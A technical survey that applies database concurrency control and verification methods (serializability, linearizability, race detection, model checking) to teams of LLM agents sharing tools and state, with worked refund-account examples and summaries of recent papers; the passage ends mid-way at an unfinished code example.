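# Applying concurrency verification methods to LLM agent teams that share tools and state

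## How agents that share an account interfere, and three methods for checking them

An LLM agent is a large language model that repeatedly reads text, sends a request to a piece of software and receives the result as more text, until its task is done. Companies now run these agents in teams. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor among the products that run several agents at once, along with Kimi Agent Swarm, which coordinates up to a hundred on one job. The agents in a team often work at the same time on the same files, database or cluster of servers, with little information about one another.

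Computer scientists have studied ordinary programs that share data for about fifty years. Concurrency control coordinates programs that run in parallel on the same data so that they do not interfere with each other's work. Concurrency verification proves, or at least checks, that they do not interfere. Three methods of checking matter here. Linearizability is a standard of correctness for shared objects such as counters and accounts, and one can test a recorded run against it. Race detection searches a recorded run for accesses to shared data whose order nothing enforced. Model checking explores every state that a small model of the system can reach. Researchers built all three for conventional software. Christopher Meiklejohn, who spent a decade studying how independent processes coordinate, argues in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026) that agent teams face the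 same problems. He considers it an open question how many of the old techniques carry over.

### What an agent can see and change

An agent acts only on its context, which contains its instructions, its own earlier output and the results that software has sent back. To learn or change anything outside the context, the agent issues a *tool call*, a structured request such as "read the balance of account 12". The files, database rows and accounts that several agents can access through tool calls are their *shared state*. An agent's *policy* maps its context to its next action. A language model's policy is usually random, so the same context can lead to different actions.

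Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent's context only grows, so a value the agent has read stays there as a fixed premise. The agent keeps reasoning from that value even after another agent changes the original, until it reads the value again or the surrounding software notifies it of the change. They also distinguish two kinds of write by what happens when software accidentally repeats one. Repeating a *blind write*, such as setting a balance to 30, does no harm because the new value does not depend on the old one. Repeating a *read-modify-write*, such as creating a payment, adds to what was already there, so the payment is made twice.

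*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) models every agent operation as three phases: reading, generating text, and writing. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which urges builders of agent systems to adopt concurrency control, puts the generation phase at seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for the tool call itself. While one agent is generating text, other agents can change whatever it read.

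### Two refunds from one account

Suppose a shop keeps a refund account that holds 100. Agents A and B each handle a complaint with the same instructions: read the balance, decide on a refund, and if the balance covers it, pay the customer and write back the new balance, or otherwise refuse. Both agents read 100 and think for a minute. A decides on 70 and B on 50.

| Step | Agent | Tool calls | Balance afterwards | Paid out so far |
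|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | read balance: 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | B | read balance: 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | A | pay 70, write balance 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | B | pay 50, write balance 50 | 50 | 120 |

The shop has paid 120 out of an account that held 100. The balance ends at 50 because B wrote last; if A had written last, it would be 30.

The table is a *history*, the recorded sequence of reads and writes in one run. An *interleaving* is one order in which the steps of several agents take effect. Two agents that each read once and write once have six possible interleavings. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, so the later agent finds too little money, refuses, and never writes. In the other four, both agents read before either writes, and the shop overpays. When A wrote 30, the 100 in B's context became a *stale read*, a value an agent still relies on after another agent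 has changed it. B then overwrote A's write, which database people call a *lost update*.

Database textbooks have taught this kind of interference for decades with nearly the same example. *The Problem* (1987), the opening chapter of Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman's textbook on database concurrency, describes two customers who deposit $100 and $100,000 at about the same time into an account holding $1,000. Both transactions read $1,000, and the account ends up with $1,100, so the $100,000 deposit is lost. The chapter attributes this interference entirely to how the transactions' steps interleave, since it can occur when every program is correct and no component fails. Meiklejohn saw agents interfere in this way in March 2026 or shortly before. Two Claude Code instances, working in separate copies of one project, each created a database migration (a script that changes the structure of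 a database) numbered 267, and the second silently overwrote the first.

In the refund case, an auditor can't detect the fault from the final balance alone. The account would hold 30 if only A's refund had gone through and 50 if only B's had, so either balance looks valid. The fault shows up only when the auditor adds the payouts to the balance. The total should stay at 100, but here it is 170 if B writes last and 150 if A does.

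### The standard of a serial order

Database theorists judge such a run by comparing it with one in which the agents take turns. A *transaction* is a group of steps that belong together, here one agent's read, decision, payment and write-back. A run is *serializable* if running its transactions one at a time, in some order, would have given the same output and left the data in the same state. The definition includes output because the final balance can look correct even when the payments are wrong. If A goes first, there is one payment of 70 and a balance of 30. If B goes first, there is one payment of 50 and a balance of 50, so neither order produces payments totaling 120.

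Comparing a long run with every serial order is impractical, since *n* transactions have *n*! orders, but a graph provides a faster test. Two operations conflict if they touch the same item and at least one of them is a write. The graph has a node for each committed transaction, and an arrow from T to U whenever an operation of T comes before a conflicting operation of U. The central theorem of *Serializability Theory*, the next chapter of the same textbook, is that a history is serializable exactly when this graph has no cycle. An arrow from T to U means that T must come before U in any equivalent serial order, so a cycle would put a transaction before itself. If there is no cycle, the transactions can be ordered so that every arrow points forwards, which gives an equivalent serial order.

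In the refund history A read the balance before B wrote it, which gives an arrow from A to B. B read the balance before A wrote it, which gives an arrow back. That is a cycle, so no serial order will do. (The graph test is a little stricter than the plain definition, as Lyu and colleagues note: a run can fail it and still happen to match a serial outcome.)

The theory suits agents because it makes no assumption about what a program computes between its reads and its writes. Each value written can be any function of everything the transaction has read so far. That computation could be a minute of a language model's reasoning, although "function" is then a loose term, since a model with a random policy can write different values after the same reads.

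*The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* (Eswaran, Gray and colleagues, 1976) makes a stronger underlying assumption, that each transaction, when run alone, takes a consistent state to another consistent state. It follows by induction that if the data start out consistent, running such transactions one after another leaves them consistent. A serializable run has the same effect as one of those serial runs, so it also leaves them consistent.

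Somebody can read the code of a bank's transfer program to check that it works correctly when it runs alone, but nobody can check an agent that way. Concurrency control removes only the errors that come from overlap. If agent A would refund 70 for a complaint worth 7 even when running alone, a serializable system will still produce the result of that refund.

### Correct calls inside an incorrect task

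Linearizability applies to single operations. Herlihy and Wing (1990), in *Linearizability*, require that each operation on an object appear to take effect at one instant between its invocation, when the call goes out, and its response. In their formal version a history *H* is a sequence of invocations and responses. Some calls may still be pending, so one may append responses to *H* to obtain *H′*, and then drop whatever calls remain unanswered, which leaves complete(*H′*). The history *H* is linearizable if some legal sequential history *S* exists such that

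- complete(*H′*) is equivalent to *S*: each process makes the same calls and gets the same results, in the same order;
- <*H* ⊆ <*S*: if one operation returned before another began in *H*, then *S* keeps them in that order.

"Legal" means that *S* obeys the object's specification for one-at-a-time use. For a balance, each read must return the value most recently written. The provision for pending calls matters in practice because a payment request that times out is a pending call, and the definition allows it either to have taken effect or not. Sela, Herlihy and Petrank (2021) report in *Linearizability*, a short note on how the condition treats pending calls, that one symbol in the published formula was missing a prime.

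In the table, the balance received read 100, read 100, write 30 and write 50, in that order. This is a legal sequential history because both reads returned the latest value and a write doesn't have to depend on any earlier read. The next read will correctly return 50. The payment service received two valid requests and carried out both. Herlihy and Wing proved that linearizability is a *local* property, which means that a system is linearizable if and only if each object in it is. The whole run is therefore linearizable, even though 120 was paid out from a balance of 100.

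Every tool call here was atomic, meaning it took effect as a single indivisible step, but the sequence of read, think and write was not. Linearizability does not guarantee that such a sequence is atomic. Herlihy and Wing describe it as a special case of strict serializability (serializability that also respects real-time order) in which each transaction is a single operation on a single object. They recommend serializability where programmers must preserve rules that span several objects.

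That stronger standard, serializability, is not local, meaning that a system can fail it even when each of its parts passes. In one of their examples, two transactions use two queues. One queue's record requires B to have run before A, and the other's requires A to have run before B, so each record is serializable by itself but no single order fits both. Linearizability is local, so a supplier can certify an account service as linearizable in isolation. But an agent's task, which may run across five services from five suppliers, has to be checked for serializability as a whole.

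### Races, and locks in the wrong place

Race detection relies on the *happened before* relation, which Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines without using a clock. Event *a* happened before *b* if both belong to the same process and *a* came first, if *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Race detectors for programs that use locks also treat the release of a lock as happening before a later acquisition of it. *Dynamic Race Detection With O(1) Samples* (2025) uses this extended order to give the usual definition of a race, which is two concurrent accesses to the same location by different threads, at least one of them a write.

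If the log records only the agents' own steps and messages, the refund run contains three races: A's read with B's write, B's read with A's write, and the two writes with each other. Suppose the log also records the database's internal lock, which guards the balance for a few milliseconds during each call. Each call in the table releases this lock before the next call acquires it, so every access to the balance is ordered. The detector then reports no races, even though the customers still receive 120 in refunds.

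The checker's result therefore depends on which locks the log records. If it records a lock around each call, the checker reports no problems, even though those locks protect nothing that matters to the shop. Holding one lock for the whole task would have prevented the overpayment.

### What an atomic debit repairs

The simplest fix is to replace the separate read and write with a conditional debit, a single atomic call that subtracts an amount only if the balance covers it. Agents then pay a customer only after the debit succeeds. A's debit of 70 and B's debit of 50 can arrive in either order, however long the agents take to think. The first succeeds and the tool rejects the second, because the remaining balance (30 after A's debit, 50 after B's) is too small to cover it. Each payout requires its own successful debit of the same amount, and no debit can take the balance below zero, so payouts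 from this account cannot exceed 100, however badly the agents reason.

Linearizability is the right guarantee for this tool because the decision that matters is made within one operation. A race detector that uses only the agents' steps would still report the two debits as a race because they conflict and are unordered, but this would be a false alarm.

Which customer gets the money still depends on timing. Eswaran and colleagues similarly observed that no consistent schedule sells an airline seat twice, but two consistent schedules can seat the passengers differently.

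The debit enforces only one rule about one number, but the shop also has a rule that each complaint earns one refund. Suppose the shop keeps two refund accounts, X and Y, and the same complaint reaches both agents. Agent A checks Y's ledger for an earlier refund on this complaint before paying from X, and agent B checks X's ledger before paying from Y. Neither finds one. Both debits are valid and succeed, so the customer is refunded twice. The conflict graph again has a cycle because each agent read a ledger before the other wrote to it, even though the agents never wrote to the same account.

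Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure of this kind on a live cluster running Kubernetes, software that runs and manages services across many servers. A faulty update had left several services on a bad software image. Agent A had to find and repair them all, and it found three when it listed the cluster. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one of those services that would later take a small share of live traffic. The canary had to match the service's current image. B read the image 4.5 seconds into the run and created the canary at 6.1 seconds. A repaired its three services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad image. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied a good image, and if B had finished first, A would have found the canary and repaired it too. Here too the agents wrote to different objects, so dividing up the writes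 in advance would not have helped.

Another special tool, a call that issues a refund for any given complaint at most once, can prevent the double refund. A designer who foresees the problem should probably build this tool, but the problem is hard to foresee. As Eswaran and colleagues observed in 1976, designers never state most of their consistency rules, yet every program depends on them.

### Protecting whole transactions

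Databases therefore offer protocols that protect transactions without requiring anyone to specify the rules the data must satisfy. Under *two-phase locking*, a transaction locks data before reading or writing it, and acquires no new lock once it has released one. Eswaran and colleagues proved that if every transaction follows this protocol, any schedule the locks permit is equivalent to a serial one. If A's lock stops others from reading or writing the balance, B waits while A thinks for a minute, then reads 30 and refuses. Many systems use shared locks for reading and exclusive locks for writing, which can cause a *deadlock*. Both agents take a shared lock on the balance, both then need the exclusive lock, and each waits indefinitely for the other. The system must then roll back one of the two transactions.

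*Optimistic concurrency control* lets transactions run without locks. Each transaction keeps its writes in a private buffer, and at commit the system checks whether anyone has changed the data it read. If someone has, the transaction starts again. In the example, A commits and B fails the check, then B reads 30 on its second attempt and refuses. The payment must also wait in the buffer until the transaction commits. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which should not hand over money until the withdrawal is certain to stand.

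*Snapshot isolation* lets each transaction read from one consistent past version of the data. The usual form also forbids two overlapping transactions from both writing the same item, which is enough for the single refund account but not for the shop with two accounts, where A writes only to X and B only to Y. Database researchers call this pattern *write skew*. Khan extends the point to agents, saying that a snapshot alone does not stop an agent from acting on a stale value and that the system must also ensure that what the agent read still holds at commit. The serializable variant of snapshot isolation prevents write skew by rejecting runs that match no serial order.

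### Searching for the failure beforehand

Locks and retries operate while the agents run, but *model checking* can be done beforehand. Someone writes a finite model of the system and states a property it should satisfy, and a program explores every state the model can reach. If a state breaks the property, the program returns the steps that lead there. A model of the original refund shop, with its one account and with "pay and write back" counted as one step, has fourteen reachable states. Payouts total 120 in two of them, and the four rows of the table show a path to one of those two.

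Khan used TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+, to apply the method to agents. TLC found a counterexample for each of four concurrency failures, in models with two agents, at most two memory cells and at most four operations. Models that small are enough to show that a failure can happen, but finding no failure in them is much weaker evidence that none can occur, because TLC searches only the model and would miss failures that involve a tool call the modeller left out.

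"Payouts never exceed 100" is a *safety property*, meaning that something bad never happens. A *liveness property* says that something good eventually happens, such as "Every justified complaint eventually gets a refund". The textbook chapter *Concurrent Objects* equates safety with correctness and liveness with progress. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a shop that refuses every refund is safe, and so is one whose two agents are deadlocked. Replacing a program's instantaneous objects with linearizable ones preserves its safety properties, but the program can lose its guarantees about probabilities, as Attiya, Enea and Welch (2021) explain in *Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations*. This is a problem for agents whose policies are random.

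### Where the guarantee should come from

There are four views on which part of an agent system should supply the guarantee. Yang and colleagues would have the framework detect conflicts and isolate every access to shared state, as a database does. Advocates of model checking would fix the agents' coordination protocol and check every state it can reach before any agent runs. Lyu and colleagues would have the software report a conflicting write and leave the affected agent to judge whether its plan still holds and repair the parts that do not. Others would extend the transaction to cover the evidence an agent relied on, its authority to act, and external effects that cannot be rolled back.

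## The case for database-style isolation at the tool boundary

Like any other database client, an agent makes a few reads, pauses, then writes. The pause is unusually long, but nothing that happens during it touches the shared data. Yang and colleagues base their case for database-style isolation on this. In their model, an action is a write if it changes the environment that the agents share, and a read if it doesn't. Reasoning changes nothing outside the agent, so it counts as local computation between a read and a write, whatever its content. Isolation then means serializability, as it does for bank transactions.

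On this view an agent is a slow database client. The software that carries out tool calls can keep agents from interfering with one another without understanding or trusting them, as long as every read and write of shared state passes through that software. The alternative is to tell the agents about one another and rely on capable models to avoid collisions. Yang and colleagues object that as a team grows, a conflict becomes almost certain however good the models are. If each pair of agents had an independent 1 percent chance of conflict, a team of thirty, with its 435 pairs, would have a 98.7 percent chance of at least one. A better model may lower the 1 percent, for instance by dividing the work more cleanly, which weakens this argument. They also raise two objections that don't depend on the arithmetic: negotiation in plain language uses up inference, and nobody can debug or audit a coordination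 skill that exists only in a model's weights.

Ports and Grittner, who added a serializable mode to PostgreSQL, were often asked why programmers couldn't simply write applications that cope with weaker guarantees. In *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012), they pointed to the Wisconsin court system, which had hundreds of tables and more than twenty full-time programmers writing new queries. To find every dangerous combination, the programmers would have to compare each transaction with every other one that might run alongside it, and do it again whenever a query changed. This analysis can't cover queries made up on the spot, because they don't exist yet when it is done. Most of an agent's tool calls are also made up on the spot, so the argument is stronger for agents than it was for the courts.

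### Enforcement compared with instructions

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tests whether instructions are enough to keep agents from interfering with each other. A manager agent divides a programming job among several engineer agents. In one version, each engineer works in a separate copy of the project and merges the result when it is ready. In the other, all the engineers share one workspace, and the manager assigns them different files and warns them not to disrupt each other's work.

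On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, agents with separate copies scored 63.3 percent. Agents in a shared workspace scored 55.5 percent, below the single agent's 57.2 percent. On Commit0-Lite, where agents write Python libraries from scratch, agents with separate copies scored 59.1 percent, those in a shared workspace 56.1 percent, and a single agent 53.1 percent, so the instructions helped on that task. Geng and Neubig attribute the difference to Commit0-Lite's explicit file structure, which makes the work easier to divide.

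These results favor enforced separation, but not serializability in particular. Lyu and colleagues rate such fork-and-merge schemes no higher than *read committed*, a weak database isolation level at which a transaction never sees another's unfinished work but may still act on values that have since changed. The comparison also used a 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may follow such warnings better.

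A narrower experiment tested whether a runtime can rely on an agent's own account of what it read. Many databases give each row a version number and accept a write only if the row still has the version that the writer saw. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) applied two forms of this check to 3,456 writes proposed by three small open models. When the check used the version number in the model's proposal, it let unsafe writes through in 4.9 percent of decisions. When it used the number that the runtime had recorded while serving the read, it let none through.

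The unsafe writes got through because models misstated the version number. Suppose an agent reads a data snapshot marked valid at version 17. Validation then fails, which moves the row to version 18. If the model mistakenly writes "18", the check passes and the system promotes an invalid snapshot. Phi-4-mini misstated the version in 43.7 percent of its proposals and produced nearly all of the unsafe writes, while the other two models mostly copied the number correctly. Larger models presumably copy it more reliably still, but the runtime already has the number, so the model doesn't need to supply it.

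### What the designer still has to decide

Yang and colleagues don't think anyone can apply database software to agents unchanged. An agent's long pause to reason causes problems for both standard strategies. A lock held through a minute of reasoning blocks every other agent that needs the data, and an optimistic check that fails at the end wastes that minute of work. Which is worse depends on how often the agents conflict, so Yang and colleagues leave that choice, and several others, to the designer.

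The designer has to choose an isolation level. A team that edits one codebase may need serializability, while agents in a debate, who mostly work on their own arguments, can use a weaker level. The designer also has to choose how much an agent locks at once. If it locks a whole file, two agents can't edit different functions in it at the same time, but locks on single functions require much more bookkeeping. Other choices are whether a transaction covers one tool call or a whole subtask, and whether to interrupt an agent as soon as its reads become invalid or let it finish and fail. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar set of database tools, including versioned workspaces and optimistic validation, but would fine-tune a language model to pick the isolation settings for each task.

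The position paper offers little evidence on most of these choices, but Zheng and colleagues have some on what to tell an agent after the runtime blocks its write. In cases where no retry could be safe, agents tried to write again 48.2 percent of the time when the notice reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. Attaching current data lowered that to 26.6 percent, and also naming the failed condition and the value that broke it lowered it to 1.6 percent. The runtime made the final decision in every case, so better notices only reduced repeat blocks of the same write.

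### Khan's model of one operation

Yang and colleagues argue for isolation in general terms, while Khan, an independent researcher, defines specific failures and proves that specific mechanisms rule them out. Khan's model has a finite set of agents, a shared memory whose cells each hold a value (or NULL before the first write) and a shared registry of available tools. Each operation has the three phases described earlier (reading, generating and writing) and adds one record to a log, whose length serves as the clock.

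When an operation begins, the runtime records which cells it read (its *read set*), their values, the contents of the tool registry and the current log length, which is the operation's read time. When the operation commits, all its writes to the shared memory take effect at once, the log grows by one record, and the new length is its write time. Generation may take a minute of real time, but the model's clock is the log length, so it advances during generation only if another operation commits.

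The first of Khan's four failures is *stale generation*. It occurs when the log contains operations *i* and *j* by different agents, and a cell *c* that *i* read and *j* wrote, such that

- read time of *i* < write time of *j* < write time of *i*, and
- the value *i* read from *c* ≠ the value *j* wrote to *c*.

The refund run meets both conditions. B read 100 at time 0, A wrote 30 at time 1, and B committed at time 2.

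A *phantom tool* is a tool that an operation found in the registry and plans to use, but that is no longer there when the operation commits. For example, an administrator might withdraw a payment service while an agent is still composing a request to use it.

The third failure, the *causal cascade*, occurs when an operation is aborted but another operation that relied on its writes, directly or through others, is not. Each record also has a flag that shows whether the operation was aborted and a list of its predecessors, the operations whose writes it relied on in this way. In the shop, a supervisor agent might approve a refund and then withdraw the approval after another agent has paid the refund, relying on that approval.

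*Tool-effect reordering* happens within a single operation, when the runtime carries out an agent's writes in a different order from the one the agent issued. For example, a system might open to customers before its database exists. It can happen with only one agent, but it belongs with the other failures because it is also an ordering fault at the tool boundary. Khan reproduced it in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. In a fifth failure, two agents see different values because they read different copies of a replicated store. This can't happen in a model with one store, and Khan treats it separately.

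### Five levels and the mechanisms behind them

Khan arranges the four failures into five levels, each of which excludes one more failure than the level below.

| Level | Newly excluded | Mechanism | How Khan ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | nothing | none | live agents |
| L1 | stale generation | locks before reading, or a check of the read set at commit | live agents |
| L2 | causal cascade | recorded predecessors and cascading aborts | sessions by live agents, replayed |
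| L3 | tool-effect reordering | release of effects in the order issued | simulated schedules; LangGraph with simulated tools |
| L4 | phantom tool | a check or a pinned copy of the registry | simulated schedules |

The levels are ordered this way for convenience. The four failures have sixteen subsets, and a runtime could exclude phantom tools without preventing stale generation. Khan acknowledges this, calls the hierarchy itself trivial, and says the contribution is the proofs that working mechanisms reach each level.

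L1 relies on the two standard protocols. In the locking runtime, an operation locks its cells before reading them. The optimistic runtime checks at commit that the values the operation read are still current.

L2 adds the list of predecessors. When an operation reads a cell, the runtime adds the cell's last writer and all of that writer's predecessors to that operation's list. If an operation is aborted, the runtime also aborts every operation that lists it. Since the lists include indirect predecessors, one pass finds every operation to abort.

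L3 uses a sequencer. Suppose the calls issued as numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on finish at times C₀, C₁, C₂ in any order at all. The sequencer releases the effect of call *k* only once every call up to *k* has finished, at time

E*k* = max(C₀, …, C*k*).

This maximum never decreases as *k* grows, so the runtime cannot release an effect before an earlier one. The argument assumes that the runtime can hold an effect back after the call has finished. It can do this with a write to its own store, but not with an email that the call itself sends. It has to run calls to tools that send such emails, or act directly in similar ways, one at a time, which is how Khan repaired the LangGraph case.

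At L4, the runtime either checks at commit that the planned tool still exists with the same signature (its declared inputs and outputs), or keeps using the definition the tool had when the operation began. The second method works in practice only if the old version of the tool still runs, and Khan leaves it to engineers to ensure that.

### Why a consistent snapshot is not enough

Consistent reads alone do not rule out stale generation, so L1 must require more. An operation's reads are consistent if every value in its read set equals the latest write to that value's cell before the operation's read time. Khan used the model checker TLC to search for a history that meets this condition and still contains stale generation. TLC found one with two agents and a single cell, after exploring 1,934 states.

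The counterexample has four steps and so five states, including the initial one. Both agents begin an operation while the log is empty, and agent 2 reads NULL from the cell. Agent 1 commits the value v₁ at time 1, and agent 2 commits at time 2 with NULL still in its record. Agent 2's read was correct, because nobody had written to the cell at time 0. This is still stale generation, because agent 1 changed the cell between agent 2's read and its commit (0 < 1 < 2 and NULL ≠ v₁). The same history is also a counterexample for larger systems, since any extra agents can stay idle.

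The snapshot condition constrains only the moment of reading, but the damage happens between the read and the commit. Khan separately proved that in any history free of stale generation, every operation either keeps its read set unchanged until it commits or has read only values that no intervening operation revised.

Databases that use snapshot isolation also ban overlapping writes, but this ban would not help if agent 2 read one cell and wrote to another. Agents that read a plan and produce something from it commonly do this.

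### What the 274 proofs cover

Khan wrote the proofs in Verus, a tool for checking Rust programs. Verus turns each claim into proof obligations, which are logical statements that an automatic solver has to prove. Khan reports 274 obligations, all of which pass.

Of these, 24 show that the detectors, which search a log for the four failures, report a failure exactly when its formal condition holds. The causal cascade is a partial exception because an ordinary log doesn't record predecessors or aborts. The cascade detector uses a cruder test, flagging any read of a value that no surviving write in the log produced. This catches every cascade that leaves such a read in the log, but it also gives a false alarm whenever an agent reads an initial value that wasn't logged.

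A further 124 obligations concern three L1 runtimes, one locking and two optimistic. The optimistic runtimes differ in whether they also check operations that write nothing. Of the 124 obligations, 40 show that simplified versions of the runtimes exclude stale generation, and 84 show that each step of the actual design corresponds to a step of the simplified version. For the optimistic runtime that does not check operations that write nothing, the result holds only if every operation writes something. Another 84 obligations cover the mechanisms for L2 to L4. The remaining 42 cover the use of locks by parallel threads, the combination of the levels, replicated storage, and the update rules of existing frameworks.

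Khan lists everything that the proofs take on trust:

- Verus itself and the solver behind it.
- Verus's standard library.
- Two axioms about encoding. Different names get different numbers, and the text "NULL" stands for the empty value.
- Three unproved statements about Rust's standard lock, which say in effect that it behaves as a lock should.

This list is short, and nothing on it looks doubtful. The larger uncertainty is whether the model fits the systems people run. Khan presents it as a proposal and did not derive it from any framework. The model also takes the recorded read set as given, so the guarantee doesn't cover a value that reached an agent by an unrecorded route. The proofs don't assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input; Khan needs that assumption only to interpret a flagged run.

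### Trials with real models

Khan ran 900 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 100 for each combination of three workloads and three runtimes. In *edit-review*, an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes. In *plan-execute*, one agent writes a plan and the next carries it out. In *triage*, a reporter writes a ticket, a triager reads it and sets a priority, and an engineer reads both and writes a resolution. The table gives the share of sessions with stale generation.

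| Runtime | Edit-review | Plan-execute | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Khan's workload design determined the results in the first two columns, but not in the triage column. The 33 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 42 percent, and it is a rate for this workload, not an estimate for deployed systems. Even so, the difference between the unguarded runtime and the other two is far too large to be chance.

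The 3 percent is three sessions. The trial used the snapshot runtime that skips its check when an operation writes nothing. In each of the three sessions, the reporter wrote the ticket twice. The triager read the first version and shared its assessment in conversation without writing a priority to the store, so the runtime did not check the read, which the second version made stale. The stricter runtime would have caught these cases, but Khan did not include it in the trial.

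The table can show a zero even when the agents didn't finish their work. In edit-review, both guarded runtimes discarded the reviewer's commit in every session. On 700 scripted runs, locking removed stale generation by dropping 40.7 percent of all operations, and snapshot isolation did so by aborting 20.7 percent. A production system would have to retry the lost work.

The live test of L2 used three models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2. In each of 600 sessions, a planner committed a short plan for an ambiguous ticket, an executor read the plan and committed a result, and a supervisor decided whether to retract the plan. Claude never retracted a plan, while GPT-4o-mini did in 15.5 percent of its sessions and Llama in 44.5 percent, for a total of 120 retractions. Khan replayed every session under an unguarded runtime and the L2 runtime. The unguarded runtime kept the executor's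 result after its plan was retracted in all 120 cases. The L2 runtime did so in none, with an upper confidence limit of 2.5 percent.

The mechanism's design largely determined both numbers. The runtime records that the executor read the plan, so it removes the executor's result whenever the plan is retracted, regardless of what the models wrote. The test shows that the mechanism runs on real sessions and how often it discards work. The executor's work survived in the 80 percent of sessions in which the supervisor retracted nothing, and was lost in the rest. Removing a record doesn't undo anything the executor has already done outside the store, so to get the full benefit, a runtime has to hold such actions back until the plan can no longer be retracted.

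### Stricter than serializability

Khan's L1 excludes stale generation, while Yang and colleagues define isolation by comparison with a serial run. Two operations show how these standards differ. Agent A reads the refund account to write a line in a daily report. Meanwhile, agent B pays a refund of 70.

| Time | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | begins, reads balance: 100 |
| 0 | B | begins, reads balance: 100 |
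| 1 | B | pays 70, writes balance 30 |
| 2 | A | writes report: "balance 100" |

A read the balance at time 0, B changed it at time 1, and A committed at time 2, so this is stale generation. But the run is serializable, because doing all of A's work before B's would give the same result. The report would show 100, the balance would be 30 and the customer would have 70. The conflict graph has one arrow, from A to B, and no cycle. The run is also strictly serializable, because the two operations overlapped in time and either may come first.

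The three remaining triage sessions seem to fit the same pattern. As Khan describes them, the order "first ticket, triager, second ticket" explains everything in the store, and a reporter could also amend a ticket after triage if the agents took turns. The engineer may still have received poor advice in those sessions, but overlap between the agents didn't cause it.

When one transaction reads a value and an overlapping one replaces it, the reader must come first in any equivalent serial order. Ports and Grittner explain that two-phase locking and classic optimistic control never allow this dependency between overlapping transactions, but PostgreSQL's method does. It aborts a transaction only when two such dependencies occur in a row, because every cycle under snapshot isolation contains such a pair. Khan calls the strict L1 runtime "serializable snapshot isolation", but its check of the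 read set works like classic optimistic control and would reject A's report, which PostgreSQL would accept.

In Khan's model the stricter condition does guarantee serializability. If reads return the current memory, each agent runs one operation at a time, and stale generation never occurs, then everything an operation read still holds when it commits, so running the operations one after another in commit order would give the same result. The condition is also easy to check because it involves only two operations, whereas serializability can depend on a third. Suppose an auditor agent, between times 1 and 2, finds a balance of 30 and no line in the report yet. The auditor must come after B and before A, but A must come before B, so adding the auditor leaves no serial order.

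The simpler rule blocks some harmless work. Zheng and colleagues paired dangerous changes with harmless ones, such as an update to an audit field irrelevant to the agent's action. Their version check, in which the runtime holds the version number, blocked 80 percent of the harmless cases. That figure depends on their mix of cases, because such a check rejects every change to the row the agent read and ignores changes elsewhere. A check on the conditions the action depends on blocked none. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 80-pound refund under a limit of 100, which remains justified if the limit drops to 90 but not if it drops to 50.

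However, somebody has to write those conditions down. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that their declared conditions did not mention, and the condition check missed all five. The version check stopped three. The other two came from changes in tables that the version check did not cover, such as a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete. A strict staleness rule therefore protects against some unforeseen hazards, but only if they show up in data the runtime monitors.

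These guarantees apply to whatever the runtime treats as one operation. Suppose it records every tool call in the refund shop as a separate operation. Each read of the balance then finishes before any agent writes, and each write has an empty read set, so stale generation never occurs and L1 holds. The shop still pays out 120. To prevent that, the runtime has to treat an agent's read of the balance and its payment a minute later as one operation. If the agents mark the boundaries of each operation, the guarantee again depends on what they say. Yang and colleagues warn that a runtime that infers the boundaries may split one piece of work in two or put too much into a single transaction.

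## The case for model-checking the coordination protocol before agents run

Isolation at the tool boundary protects data, but agents also wait for one another to release locks, finish reviews and hand over work. A mistake in the rules for these steps can stop the whole team even if every value the agents read is current. Advocates of model checking treat the rules as a small program that they can check before any agent runs.

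*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for model-checking the protocol before agents run, since adding locks to a team often just replaces races with deadlocks. Messages bring a similar risk, since an agent can wait for a reply that never comes. These faults depend on rare timings, so a protocol can succeed in every trial and stall later when the agents act in an order the trials didn't cover. A central program that schedules all the agents avoids most such faults, but the agents lose their independence.

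### From a task description to a monitored run

TraceFix starts from a task described in ordinary language. A language model first writes the *topology*, which lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the message channels between them. Each channel runs in one direction, delivers messages in the order sent, and accepts only listed labels such as "submit" or "revise". A conventional program then checks that the topology is well formed. For example, it checks that no channel leads to an agent that doesn't exist.

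The language model then writes a PlusCal process for each agent. PlusCal looks like ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+. Each process contains only coordination steps: acquire a lock, send a message, wait for one, choose a branch, release the lock. It leaves out the agent's reasoning and writing between those steps.

Next, the model checker TLC tests the processes for four main properties:

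- No two agents hold the same lock.
- The agents never reach a state in which none of them can move and the work is unfinished.
- No agent finishes while it still holds a lock.
- No message remains unread once all the agents have finished.

Each channel holds at most three messages by default, which keeps the number of states finite. If a protocol can exceed that limit, TLC reports an error.

When TLC finds a violation, the language model uses the counterexample to edit the PlusCal processes, but not the topology, and TLC searches again. Once a search finds no violations, TraceFix copies each process word for word into the prompt of the agent that will follow it. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any lock or message operation that the topology doesn't allow.

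### Two agents and two locks

One protocol in the TraceFix benchmark coordinates developers who add features to the same codebase. In its first version, a developer agent and a "CI runner", an agent that builds and tests the code, took two locks in opposite orders. Simplified, the two processes were:

```
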